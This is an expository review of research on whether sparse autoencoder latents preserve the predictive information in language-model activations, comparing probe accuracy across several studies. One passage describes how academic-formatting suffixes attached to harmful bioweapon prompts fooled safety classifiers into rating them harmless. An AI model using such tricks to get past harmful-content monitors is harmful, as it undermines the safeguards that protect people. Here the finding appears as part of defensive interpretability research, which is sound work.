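# Do Sparse Autoencoder Features Keep the Predictive Information of the Dense Activations They Decompose?

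## Sparse autoencoders, probes and predictive information

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite a vector of numbers computed inside a larger network as a much longer vector in which almost every entry is zero. Researchers hope that each nonzero entry will stand for something a person can name, such as a language or a chemical group. Somebody who wants to flag harmful requests to a chatbot, or to forecast whether a clinical trial will finish, can train a classifier on either vector. A classifier trained on the longer vector might be less accurate, and researchers disagree about how much less.

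### Activations and neurons

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector per token, called the activation, x. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, x has 4,096 entries. In networks that process molecules or neutrino events, a single activation may describe a whole input.

Reading a layer neuron by neuron often works badly, because the same neuron (one unit of the network, which contributes one number) can respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. As *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) summarises it, a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and fits in more concepts than it has neurons by letting those directions overlap slightly. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions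 at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly so. The overlaps do little harm to the model as long as few concepts are present at once, but they make individual neurons hard to interpret, since each carries a little of many concepts.

SAEs exist because neurons are often, though not always, hard to read. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the neurons in a model's feed-forward blocks provide as sparse a set of building blocks as SAEs do, and notes that some neurons are readable.

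### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An ordinary autoencoder compresses a vector into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct it, while an SAE may use more numbers than the original vector has, provided that most of them are zero. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) places the method within sparse coding, an older technique that represents each data point as a sum of a few items from a large set.

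The network has two halves. In the basic version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, the encoder computes

z = ReLU(A(x − b) + c)

and the decoder computes

x̂ = Dz + b.

A and D are matrices, and b and c are vectors of offsets, all learned during training. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The long vector z is the code, and each of its coordinates is a latent. The columns of D form the dictionary, with one direction per latent. The decoder rebuilds the activation by multiplying each active latent's direction by the latent's value and adding the results. The sum, x̂, is the reconstruction, and the reconstruction error is e = x − x̂.

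SAEs vary a lot in size. *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) uses an SAE on clinical-trial protocols that turns each Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activation x into 65,536 latents, 16 times the dimension of x.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared length of the error, which keeps the code tied to the activation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that without this term, the encoder could produce sparse labels that preserve nothing of x. The second term adds up the sizes of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how strongly. The two terms conflict. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) observe in *Jumping Ahead* that, for a given training method and dictionary size, more sparsity typically means a worse reconstruction.

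Three versions of the SAE recur in the literature, and they differ in how they enforce sparsity:

- ReLU SAEs rely on the penalty λ‖z‖₁, which also has the unwanted effect of shrinking the latents that stay active.
- TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest latents for each activation, set the rest to zero and need no penalty.
- JumpReLU SAEs set a latent to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, which training adjusts separately for each latent, and penalise the number of active latents directly. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses this version.

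The average number of active latents per activation is the SAE's L0.

The SAE loss contains no labels. Training rewards an SAE for reconstructing the largest differences between activations, but a label may depend on a very small one. Explained variance, the usual measure of fidelity, has the same limitation. It is the share of the activations' variance that x̂ accounts for, so it can be very high when one large, easily reconstructed direction dominates. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports SAEs that explain 99.96% of the variance while leaving 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Fidelity measures therefore cannot establish whether the information about a label survives, and testing this requires trying to predict the label.

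### Probes and their scores

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's internal vectors as input. The most common kind, logistic regression, takes a weighted sum w·x of the entries of x, adds a constant, and converts the result into a probability that the label is 1. Researchers keep probes simple because a linear probe succeeds only where the label already lies roughly along one direction, while a more powerful classifier might derive the label through its own computation.

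Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) make the usual comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a newspaper headline ran on the front page. For each task, they ran a language model on the prompts and took the activation at the last token. They trained dense probes to predict the label from that vector. For the SAE probes, they passed the same vector through the encoder and ranked the latents by how much each one's average value differed between positive and negative training examples. They then fitted a logistic regression, called a k-sparse probe, on only the top k latents. The experimenter chooses k independently of the SAE's L0.

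AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positives and the share of negatives that the probe classifies correctly. The averaging matters when one outcome is rare. If 90% of trials finish, a classifier that always predicts completion is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the level of chance. On trial completion, Shen reports a balanced accuracy of 65.2% for a sparse probe on the presence or absence of named latents, and 61.0% for a language model that reads the protocol and answers directly.

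AUC depends only on how the probe ranks examples, while balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold that separates yes from no. A probe with a perfect ranking and a bad threshold can have an AUC of 1 and a balanced accuracy of 50%. An SAE might therefore appear to lose no predictive information by one score and a lot by the other. For numerical labels, the usual score is R², the share of the label's variance that the prediction accounts for.

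### Five inputs, five answers

"Does the SAE cost information?" sounds like one question. But there are five different things from which a classifier might predict the label.

| Input | Classifier | What the result bears on |
|---|---|---|
| x, the activation | dense probe | the benchmark for the others |
| z, the full code | full-code probe | whether the latents jointly carry the label in a form the probe can use |
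| k selected latents | k-sparse probe | whether a short, readable list is enough |
| x̂, the reconstruction | reconstruction probe | whether the label survives the round trip back to the original space |
| e, the reconstruction error | probe on the error | whether the part left out also carries the label |

Even for a single SAE, the measured loss of predictive information can be small, substantial or negative, depending on the property predicted and whether the probe reads x̂ or z. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) studied a network that designs molecules. Its activations have 256 entries, and their SAE turns these into 1,024 latents, with 64 active on average. They trained linear probes on x for eleven chemical properties and then applied the same probes, unchanged, to x̂. The median property kept 98.3% of its score, but R² for flexibility fell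 by 0.116 from 0.694, about a sixth. For drug-likeness, a probe on the code z scored 0.033 higher than the probe on x.

They measured the losses by applying a probe trained on x, unchanged, to x̂. The probe's score for each molecule therefore shifts by exactly w·e, the part of the error that lies along the probe's direction. A new probe trained on x̂ might recover some of what the old one lost. The drop for flexibility is thus a fair measure of the effect of swapping x̂ into an existing system, but it probably overestimates the information x̂ has lost.

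Results for small numbers of latents can look much worse than these. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports a linear probe that predicts the error in a particle's reconstructed angle with an AUC of 0.925, while no single latent passes the validation tests for the same target. When Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in requests to a chatbot, a probe on one latent could not fit even the training data, but a probe on about twenty latents could.

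Information can survive in an SAE's latents even when a probe on a single latent fails. Chanin and colleagues give an example from an SAE for the model Gemma-2-2B. One latent is active on most words beginning with S but inactive on "short". A second latent, specific to "short", is active instead, and its dictionary direction includes a component of "starts with S". That direction is only about a fifth as well aligned with the concept as the main latent's direction is, but the second latent takes a value about five times as large, so the decoder adds back a similar amount. The reconstruction therefore still contains the fact that "short" starts with S, even though the latent a person would have labelled "starts with S" is inactive. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues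 (2026), concludes from it that an inactive latent does not prove the information is absent.

Engels and Smith (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the error e has plenty of structure. A linear function of x can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length, so e plausibly carries information about some labels. But a probe that succeeds on e would not show that z lacks the same information, because both parts can carry information about the same label.

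### Why processing cannot add information

So far the comparisons have been about scores. There is also a theorem. Write I(y; x) for the mutual information between a label y and the activation x, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about y that comes from knowing x. The encoder computes z from x alone and the decoder computes x̂ from z alone. It follows that

I(y; x̂) ≤ I(y; z) ≤ I(y; x).

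This is the data-processing inequality. Because z can be computed from x, having both x and z is no more informative about y than having x alone. Having both is also at least as informative as having z alone, so x is at least as informative about y as z. The same argument shows that z is at least as informative about y as x̂. The first step loses exactly I(y; x | z), the information about y that x adds once z is known. This loss is zero when z keeps all the information in x about y, even if z discards much else.

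Since x = x̂ + e, the reconstruction x̂ and the error e together determine x, so together they contain all the information about the label that x contains. The question is how much a classifier loses without e.

The theorem is easy to misapply because it compares z only with the x from which the encoder computed it. Many studies pool latents over all the tokens of a text, for instance by taking each latent's maximum, and then compare the result with a dense probe on the last token only. The pooled code comes from many activations, so it may well contain more information than the last token's activation, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. If the SAE does better in such a comparison, pooling may be the reason.

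### Why a probe can do better anyway

The inequality seems to rule out the drug-likeness result, in which a probe on z beats a probe on x, because z contains no more information than x.

Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computation, but a linear probe is far more limited. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with encrypted messages. An intercepted message and the public key together contain all the information in the plain text, because unlimited computation could recover it. Nobody with ordinary computing resources, however, can use them to predict anything about the plain text. Decryption makes that information usable without adding any information in Shannon's sense.

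Their definition turns this into a quantity one can measure. Fix a family V of predictors that the observer may use, say all linear probes. Let H_V(y | x) be the lowest average value of −log f(y | x) that any predictor f in V achieves, where f(y | x) is the probability that f gives to the true label. Let H_V(y) be the same thing for predictors that must ignore x. Usable information is the difference:

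I_V(x → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | x).

If V contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. *Conditional probing* (2021) adds that two representations are then equally useful if each determines the other. With a smaller V, the form of the representation also matters. If V consists of linear regressions with fixed Gaussian noise, usable information is R² multiplied by the variance of the label, so the chemists' R² scores are a measure of usable information.

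Xu and colleagues say that usable information violates the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) denies this because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is only about wording, since the inequality is a theorem about mutual information, and no such theorem holds for usable information, which is a different quantity.

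A toy case shows how an SAE can help a linear probe. Let x be a single number distributed symmetrically around zero, and let the label be 1 when |x| > 1 and 0 otherwise. A linear probe on x has an AUC of 0.5, because half of the positives lie at the top of the scale and half at the bottom. Now take an SAE with two latents, max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0). At most one is active at a time, and their difference reconstructs x exactly. Their sum is |x|, so a linear probe on z that weights them equally reaches an AUC of 1. The SAE adds no information, but its encoder applies a nonlinear step that a linear probe on x cannot.

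An SAE can also make a label harder for a probe to predict. If many words that begin with S have their own latents, as "short" does, a full-code probe needs a suitable weight for each of those latents, whereas a dense probe needs only a single direction. The full-code probe can learn these weights only from training examples in which the latents are active. If "short" never appears in training, the probe can't learn the weight for its latent, so it misses the information even though the code contains it and a linear formula for it exists. Xu and colleagues prove a general bound that applies here. The error in estimating usable information from a sample shrinks as the sample grows, but the bound is looser for richer families of predictors. A linear probe on a code with 65,536 latents has sixteen times as many weights to fit as a probe on the original activation.

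### Reconstruction probes are full-code probes in disguise

Many experiments test the SAE through x̂, because x̂ has the same shape as x and the two can be compared directly. How much can we learn about z from such a test?

Take any linear probe on the reconstruction, with weights w. Leaving aside the constant offset b, which the probe's own constant absorbs, its score is

w·x̂ = w·(Dz) = (Dᵀw)·z.

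The right-hand side is a linear probe on the full code, in which each latent's weight is the dot product of w with that latent's dictionary direction. So every linear probe on x̂ is also a linear probe on z. The converse is false, because a full-code probe can set each latent's weight freely. A reconstruction probe has only as many free weights as x has entries, and the dictionary then determines the weight of every latent. In the toy case above, the dictionary directions are +1 and −1, so any probe on x̂ must give the two latents opposite weights, but the probe that solves the problem gives them equal weights. A reconstruction probe therefore scores 0.5 and a full-code probe scores 1, even though x̂ equals x exactly.

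The best linear probe on z is therefore at least as good as the best linear probe on x̂, as measured by the loss that both minimise. If a probe on x̂ matches the probe on x, a probe on z can too, at least in principle, and a probe on z may still match it even if the probe on x̂ falls short. Smith and colleagues found that a probe on x̂ trailed a probe on x by 0.0018 in AUC on ordinary test data and by 0.048 on prompts drawn from different sources with unfamiliar jailbreaks, and they take this to suggest that SAEs discard information relevant to harmful intent. Their results establish a drop in performance for linear probes on x̂, but it does not follow that probes on z drop by the same amount.

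This result has two qualifications, so reconstruction probes are still worth considering. First, "best" here means best with unlimited data. When training examples are few, the dictionary's restriction on the weights can help. A probe on x̂ that has found the "starts with S" direction automatically gives the "short" latent some weight, even if the word never occurred in training, because the decoder adds that direction back. A full-code probe has to learn that weight from examples. Second, the weights Dᵀw are rarely sparse. Almost every latent whose direction is not orthogonal to w receives some weight, so a reconstruction probe may draw on thousands of latents at once. Its success would not show that a person could read the prediction off a short list of latents, and it may do better or worse than a k-sparse probe.

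### Four views

Researchers have drawn four conclusions from evidence of this kind. Some hold that the decomposition loses little or no predictive information, so a classifier on latents can be both readable and about as accurate as a dense probe. Others, citing mainly Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks, hold that SAEs discard information that dense probes use. A third group accepts that information is lost but attributes the loss to current dictionaries, which better training might improve; Smith and colleagues list this among the possible explanations for their own results. A fourth group holds that predicting known labels is the wrong test, because the value of an SAE lies in finding concepts that nobody had thought to label, as the position paper *Position* (2025) argues.

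## The view that the decomposition costs little or nothing

An SAE code z has tens of thousands of latents, compared with a few thousand entries in the dense activation x, and the decoder can usually reconstruct most of the variance in x from z. When it does, on this view, a label that lies along a prominent direction of x should be nearly as easy to predict from z as from x, as long as the classifier can use all the latents.

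The code could even be the better input. Nearly every entry of x is nonzero for every example, so a dense probe has to find its direction among thousands of numbers. In the code, only a hundred or so latents are active at a time. If a few of them represent the concept, a simple classifier can find the right combination from few examples and is less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. Kantamneni and colleagues started from this hypothesis, though they ended up sceptical.

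### Classifiers on pooled latents

Some early evidence came from Anthropic's *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), in which Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons. They worked with the middle layers of an 18-layer transformer and Claude 3 Sonnet, whose SAE had a million latents. Both SAEs had been trained on extra biology text. They asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

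Each token of a prompt has its own code, so a classifier for whole prompts has to choose among the codes or combine them. Bricken and colleagues tried both, using either the latents at the last token or max-pooling, which takes each latent's largest value anywhere in the prompt. They fitted logistic regressions to the latents with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and to the dense activations with a penalty that only shrinks the weights.

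All the training prompts were synthetic. On synthetic test prompts, max-pooled latents did about as well as the activations in the small model, perhaps slightly better, and they did best in Sonnet. On a test set labelled "human", last-token classifiers beat max-pooled ones, and in Sonnet the activations did slightly better than the latents. Bricken and colleagues suspect overfitting, since max-pooling gives the classifier about a hundred times as many active latents per prompt.

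Their most striking result for latents came from a test of distribution shift. They translated one synthetic test set into other languages and encodings, including Korean, Hebrew and base64, a way of writing data as plain characters. The classifier on latents scored an AUC of 0.96, and the one on dense activations scored 0.90. The gap is sizeable, but it comes from one dataset and has no error bars.

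They also trained decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time. Trees trained on the latents did better than trees trained on the activations, as one would expect if single latents stand for single concepts and single entries of x do not. But both kinds of tree did worse than logistic regression, which can combine all the entries of x at once and so depends less on having convenient coordinates.

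A classifier on latents that is only as accurate as a dense one can still be useful, because its weights can reveal a weakness that both share. Bricken and colleagues found that one latent with a large weight towards "harmless" was active on requests for academic formatting, such as a word count or italic headings, because of an accident in the synthetic data. They wrote three suffixes in this style and attached each to 300 harmful prompts, and both classifiers rated almost all of the 900 results harmless. The dense classifier's weights gave no such clue to the weakness. When the team built suffixes from the activation entries with the largest weights, the attack mostly failed.

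In a further experiment by Bricken and colleagues, a classifier trained on the reconstruction error alone did about as well as one trained on the latents or on the activations. They did not pursue this result, but suggest that the shrinkage from the sparsity penalty leaves a small remnant of each active latent's direction in the error. In that case the error would largely duplicate what the latents contain. Where the latents did worse than the activations, adding the error classifier's prediction as an extra input raised performance to match the activations. Overall, they cautioned that raw activations are a strong baseline and may be preferable where performance matters most.

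Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, made a bolder claim, that latents outperform activations. They used three Gemma 2 models (2B, 9B and the instruction-tuned 9B) with ready-made Gemma Scope SAEs whose L0 was close to 100. Their tasks included detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages. They added up the codes of all the tokens in a text,

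F = z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ,

and then binarised the sum, replacing each entry of F with 1 if it exceeded 1 and with 0 otherwise. The result is roughly a list of which latents were active somewhere in the text. A logistic regression on the whole list was their full-code probe. They compared it with a dense probe on the last token and with a classifier on weighted word counts.

Gallifant and colleagues scored the classifiers by macro F1, which averages the F1 score over the classes. F1 combines the share of the classifier's picks that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The latents scored above 0.8, and above 0.85 on average in the two larger models. On multilingual toxicity, the team reports 0.85 to 0.90 for binarised latents, 0.80 to 0.85 for activations, and 0.75 to 0.80 for a short list of the latents that differed most between the classes. In another test, latents from the 2B model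 were nearly as good as the instruction-tuned 9B model's own latents at predicting whether the 9B model would answer a question correctly.

The detailed toxicity scores in their appendix look less impressive. They cover two 9B models, three layers, and original and translated text. The latents lead the activations in seven of the twelve comparisons, trail in four and tie in one. At the best-known layer, the middle one of the base model, the latents score 0.794 and the activations 0.792. The latents' average lead over all twelve comparisons is less than 0.001. This is good evidence that the latents match the activations on this task, but hardly any evidence that they do better.

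Gallifant and colleagues also found that scores fell as the SAEs got wider, most steeply without binarisation. So a wider SAE doesn't necessarily help, since it also gives the classifier more weights to learn.

### Sixty datasets and a change of mind

The MIT team behind the 113-task study was more hopeful at first. In 2024, after a two-week research sprint, Kantamneni, Engels and their colleagues reported that dense probes on SAE encodings were competitive with probes on activations. They tested more than 60 binary classification datasets, using the last-token activations of Gemma 2 9B and a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents and an L0 of 193. "Dense" is a little misleading, because they kept only the 100 latents that differed most between the classes. These were k-sparse probes with k = 100, so the results provide little evidence of how well a probe on the full code would perform.

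Calling the SAE probes "competitive" was also generous, even though the team gave the baselines an advantage by choosing the best of the five on the test data. Across datasets and training-set sizes, the SAE probes beat the best baseline 27% of the time, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 training examples.

The SAE probes did better when 30% of the training labels were flipped, beating logistic regression on activations on more than 40% of the datasets. The team's explanation was that a small set of meaningful latents gives a probe few ways to fit a wrong label. The SAE probes had no such advantage under distribution shift. They lost badly on translated text, which the team attributed to the SAEs having been trained mostly on English. One latent detected the phrase "control group" perfectly in English but stayed inactive on its Spanish, German and French translations. This is hard to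 reconcile with Anthropic's 0.96 against 0.90, and suggests that robustness across languages depends on the particular SAE.

In the first version, Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit. They withdrew that claim when they expanded the work into a full paper in February 2025, saying that proper baselines had overturned their early conclusions favouring SAEs. SAE probes did not consistently beat the baselines, and ordinary logistic regression on activations worked just as well even in the case studies that had most excited the team, such as finding mislabelled sentences in a grammar dataset.

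They retracted a claim about usefulness, which is easy to confuse with a claim about parity. A probe that always loses by 0.002 adds nothing to a toolkit whose only purpose is accuracy, but someone who needs to interpret the classifier might happily accept that loss.

### Search and protein stability

Search is more demanding than classification because it compares whole vectors, whereas a classifier needs only the information relevant to one label. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, studied SimLM, a model that turns a query or passage into a single vector, called an embedding, so that relevant passages lie close to the query. They trained SAEs on the embeddings of about 8.8 million passages and half a million queries from MS MARCO, a standard search dataset. They then ran the search with the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original embeddings.

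The table gives their results by the number of active latents. MRR@10 scores each query by the rank of the first relevant passage in the top ten results, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and averages the scores over queries. Recall@1,000 is the share of relevant passages that appear in the top thousand. The last column gives the results of a readability test in which a language model received nine passages that strongly activate a latent and one that does not activate it, and had to pick the odd one out.

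| Active latents | Explained variance | MRR@10 | Recall@1,000 | Odd one out found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original embedding | n/a | 0.411 | 0.986 | n/a |
| 32 | 81% | 0.328 | 0.964 | 86% |
| 48 | 84% | 0.338 | 0.968 | 83% |
| 64 | 85% | 0.347 | 0.973 | 81% |
| 128 | 89% | 0.371 | 0.980 | 76% |

Whether this counts as parity depends on the metric. With 128 active latents, recall is almost intact, but MRR@10 falls by a tenth, and with 32 it falls by a fifth. The relevant passage nearly always stays in the top thousand but slips a few places near the top, where scores are closest. That makes sense, because any part of a passage's reconstruction error that lies along the query's direction changes that passage's score, and with millions of passages, small changes are enough to reorder the top results. Park and colleagues did not retrain anything to compensate.

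They also built a search method that skips the reconstruction and matches queries to passages by their shared latents, much as older search engines match words. With about 65 latents per passage, it reached an MRR@10 of 0.368, well short of 0.411.

The best single case for parity comes from biology. In *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga (2026) fine-tuned a small protein model, ESM-2 8M, to predict the temperature at which a nanobody, a small single-domain antibody, loses its structure. They used 522 nanobodies with known melting temperatures. The model's activations have 320 entries per amino acid. They then trained an SAE with 10,240 latents, about 1% of them active, on the fine-tuned model's activations for 100,000 other nanobodies.

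For the comparison, they fitted one linear model to the latents averaged over the whole protein and another to the activations averaged the same way. On 147 test proteins, the rank correlation between predicted and true temperatures was 0.787 from the latents and 0.780 from the activations. The 95% interval for the dense model alone runs from 0.689 to 0.849, so the latents' lead of 0.007 is not meaningful. The two models also made practically the same predictions, which correlate at 0.993. This is more telling than the similar scores, because two models can reach the same score by making different mistakes.

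The conditions were favourable, though, because Murakami and colleagues trained the SAE on a model already fine-tuned to predict melting temperature. Fine-tuning probably made temperature one of the main ways in which the activations differ, and an SAE that minimises squared error keeps the main differences first. Murakami and colleagues similarly explain that fine-tuning concentrates the activations around fewer directions, all relevant to the task. In the original model, before fine-tuning, the latents again did at least as well as the activations, scoring 0.739 against 0.695, but the two sets of predictions matched less closely, with a correlation of only 0.890.

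### How much of the advantage is pooling?

The main objection to the favourable classification results is that the comparison was unequal. Gallifant and colleagues gave their SAE probe the summed latents of every token, but gave their dense probe only the last token's activation. If a toxic phrase comes early in a long message, the sum is certain to include the latents that were active on it, but the last token's activation contains information about the phrase only if the model carried it forward.

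Bricken and colleagues pooled both the latents and the activations, taking the maximum of each latent and of each entry of x across the prompt's tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues object that this puts the activations at a disadvantage. The maximum of a latent shows how strongly some concept appeared anywhere in the prompt. A single entry of x usually has no such clear meaning, because the model tends to represent concepts as directions that run across many entries. Taking the maximum of each entry separately therefore combines numbers from different tokens into a vector that may not resemble any activation the model computed.

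Their alternative is an attention-pooled probe, which learns which tokens to look at. It has two learned vectors, q and v, each as long as an activation. Writing xₜ for the activation at token t, the probe first gives each token a weight:

aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·xₛ).

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The probe's score for the text is then

Σₜ aₜ (v·xₜ).

The vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v is the direction the probe reads from the weighted activations. If q is zero, all tokens count equally and the probe averages the activations. If q is large, nearly all the weight can fall on one token. Either way, the probe uses whole activations, so it can read a direction that runs across many entries. Bricken and colleagues had suggested attention-based pooling as a possible improvement for both latents and activations.

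Kantamneni and colleagues tested the objection on a random selection of their datasets, using SAE probes on 128 latents. When both the SAE and dense probes used only the last token, the SAE probe won on 2.2% of datasets. When they max-pooled the latents but left the dense probe on the last token, the SAE probe won on 19.6%. They then added attention-pooled dense probes and used validation data to choose between the last-token and pooled versions for each method. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent advantage had come from the weaker dense baseline.

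These percentages are based on few cases. The paper mentions 60 datasets, but its table of scores lists 46, and the three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The direction of the change from nine wins to four is clear, but its exact size is unreliable.

Win rates are also a poor measure of parity because they ignore the margin. The same table gives AUCs for three dense probes and six SAE probes on each dataset. The best dense probe leads the best SAE probe by a median of only 0.001. The best SAE probe is ahead on eight datasets, and the two are equal to three decimals on fourteen. This comparison is somewhat biased toward the SAEs, since their best score is chosen from six probes and the dense best from only three. Many of the tasks are also too easy to separate the methods, as the best dense probe scores 0.99 or more on 22 of the 46 datasets.

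The losses are concentrated in a few harder tasks. On five datasets, the best dense probe beats the best SAE probe by more than 0.04. In one, the task is to tell whether a New York address is in Manhattan. The last-token dense probe scores 0.780, the best SAE probe 0.805 and the attention-pooled dense probe 0.872, so the SAE would have looked like an improvement if compared only with the last-token baseline. Another of the five concerns the logical relation between two sentences. Pooling does not help the dense probe there, but the last-token version still beats the best SAE probe, 0.856 to 0.807.

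Probes on 128 latents usually lose almost nothing on these tasks, but the worst losses are not tiny. Someone with a new task can't know in advance whether its loss will be like those of the five worst tasks. The losses may also come from the limit of 128 latents as much as from the SAE.

### What pooling does not explain

Lamsiyah and colleagues warn in their survey against attributing the whole disagreement between the optimists and the sceptics to pooling. Gallifant's team and Kantamneni's both examined pooled latents, so the presence of pooling alone cannot explain why they reached different conclusions. Kantamneni's experiment shows that the choice of baseline matters within one study. Attributing the difference between the studies to the baseline would require an experiment that matches the model, data, latent selection and classifier, and changes only the baseline.

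Binarisation is one of these other differences. Kantamneni and colleagues tried it in their pooled experiment, also with a threshold of 1, and found that it made the SAE probes worse. But they applied the threshold to each latent's maximum across tokens, while Gallifant and colleagues applied it to the sum. A latent with the value 0.3 on each of four tokens has a sum of 1.2 and a maximum of 0.3, so it counts as present if the values are summed and absent if the maximum is taken. Kantamneni and colleagues also kept only 128 latents, while Gallifant and colleagues used them all. Because of these differences, the pooled experiment isn't a replication, but it is a reason to doubt that binarisation helps in general.

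Another favourable result cannot be due to pooling, because the task requires none. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a filter for personal information in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. Goodfire, which develops interpretability methods commercially, ran the messages through Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to decide whether each token belonged to a name, an address, a phone number or an email address. Both kinds of probe therefore saw the same tokens. For privacy reasons, all the training data were synthetic, but the final test used real messages in English and Japanese.

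On the real messages, the SAE probes found a larger share of the personal information than either the dense probes or attention probes that Goodfire had tuned extensively. Rakuten deployed the SAE version. The comparison used the classifier that worked best for each input, which was a random forest for the latents and XGBoost for the activations. Both use decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time, and Anthropic had also found latents to be the better input for this kind of classifier.

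Goodfire was surprised by the result and offers several possible reasons. The shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in earlier studies. The SAE was comparatively small, with eight latents per activation dimension, so fewer of its latents may have been too narrow to appear in a small training set. Much of the text was also in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support. Tests on data like the training set give this last reason some support, since the SAE probes beat the dense ones on Japanese and on mixed text but not on English alone. But the Japanese tests also used a different version of the model and a larger SAE, so the difference may not be due to language alone.

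## The view that it discards information dense probes use

If a label depends on a direction along which activations vary little, an SAE can leave that direction out without raising its training loss much, but a dense probe can still use it. Sceptics think this happens often enough to matter.

Their main evidence comes from two 2025 studies, which both found that probes on SAE latents usually do worse than dense probes. This result alone doesn't show that the latents lack the information, because a probe can also fail when it has access to too few latents or when its training examples aren't enough to identify the right ones.

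### 113 datasets and a quiver of arrows

Kantamneni and colleagues took their 113 tasks from many sources. Some are about facts, such as whether a historical figure was a politician. Others are about whether a text message is spam, a piece of code is in Python, or one sentence follows from another. The prompts range from 5 to 1,024 tokens, and the test sets contain 1,945 examples on average. The main experiments use layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and the Gemma Scope SAEs for that layer.

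For each task, the team trained five kinds of classifier on the dense activations, with ten settings of each:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary most
- nearest neighbours, which labels an example by the training examples closest to it
- XGBoost
- a small neural network

For the SAEs, they used only k-sparse probes, with k set to 16 or 128. They probed three SAEs, with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents, so each task had six SAE probes.

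Somebody with a new task has to commit to a classifier before seeing any test results. Kantamneni and colleagues designed a comparison, the "quiver of arrows" test, that imitates this situation. Each classifier is an arrow, and the test measures whether adding SAE probes to the quiver helps:

1. Train all the baselines and score them on validation data, which is separate from both the training and the test data.
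2. Take the baseline with the highest validation AUC and record its AUC on the test data.
3. Add the SAE probes to the baselines and choose again by the same rule.
4. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

Suppose XGBoost has the highest validation AUC of the baselines, 0.90, and a test AUC of 0.88. An SAE probe with a validation AUC of 0.91 would replace it, but that probe's test AUC is 0.87. Adding SAE probes to the options has therefore lowered the test AUC by 0.01. If no SAE probe beats XGBoost on the validation data, XGBoost is still chosen and the difference is zero.

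With plenty of training data and balanced classes, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks because it did at least as well as the baselines on validation data, and performance on the test data fell slightly. The choice of classifier did not change on the other 99 tasks, so the fall came entirely from the 14, where the SAE probes did slightly worse than the baselines on average.

An extra option can lower the score because validation results are partly luck. With 1,024 training examples, the team held out a fifth of them, about 205, for validation. Comparing more classifiers on so few examples makes it more likely that the one with the best result was just lucky. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that adding several SAE probes at once may count against the SAE probes for this reason. But the SAE probes also did worse on average in a direct comparison of test scores, which involved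 no validation step. The team used layer 20 because the baselines do best there, which may disadvantage the SAEs, but they also chose the SAEs and the values of k partly by test score, which favors the SAEs.

### Scarce data, rare labels and wrong labels

The team had expected dense probes to win when data were plentiful, but hoped that SAE probes would do better in harder conditions.

To test scarce data, they trained the classifiers at 20 training sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples. SAE probes often won the validation round when examples were very few, but this is weak evidence of their quality because several classifiers tend to reach a perfect validation AUC on a handful of examples, and the team broke ties in favour of the SAE probes. The test scores, which are more informative, did not improve on average at any training size.

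To study class imbalance, the team varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, using the same share in the test set. SAE probes scored best on the validation data more often at the extremes, but again with no average gain on the test data.

Label noise required a different comparison, because it affects the validation labels as well as the training labels, so choosing by validation score no longer makes sense. The team flipped up to half of the labels and compared logistic regression on the activations with a single SAE probe, which used 128 latents from the smallest SAE. The SAE probe did worse on average but better in many individual cases. This fits with the team's more hopeful early result on label noise, since a method can win fairly often and still have the lower average. Goodfire got a more favourable result in its work for Rakuten, where SAE probes beat dense probes after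 the researchers mislabelled the category of some personal information in the training data.

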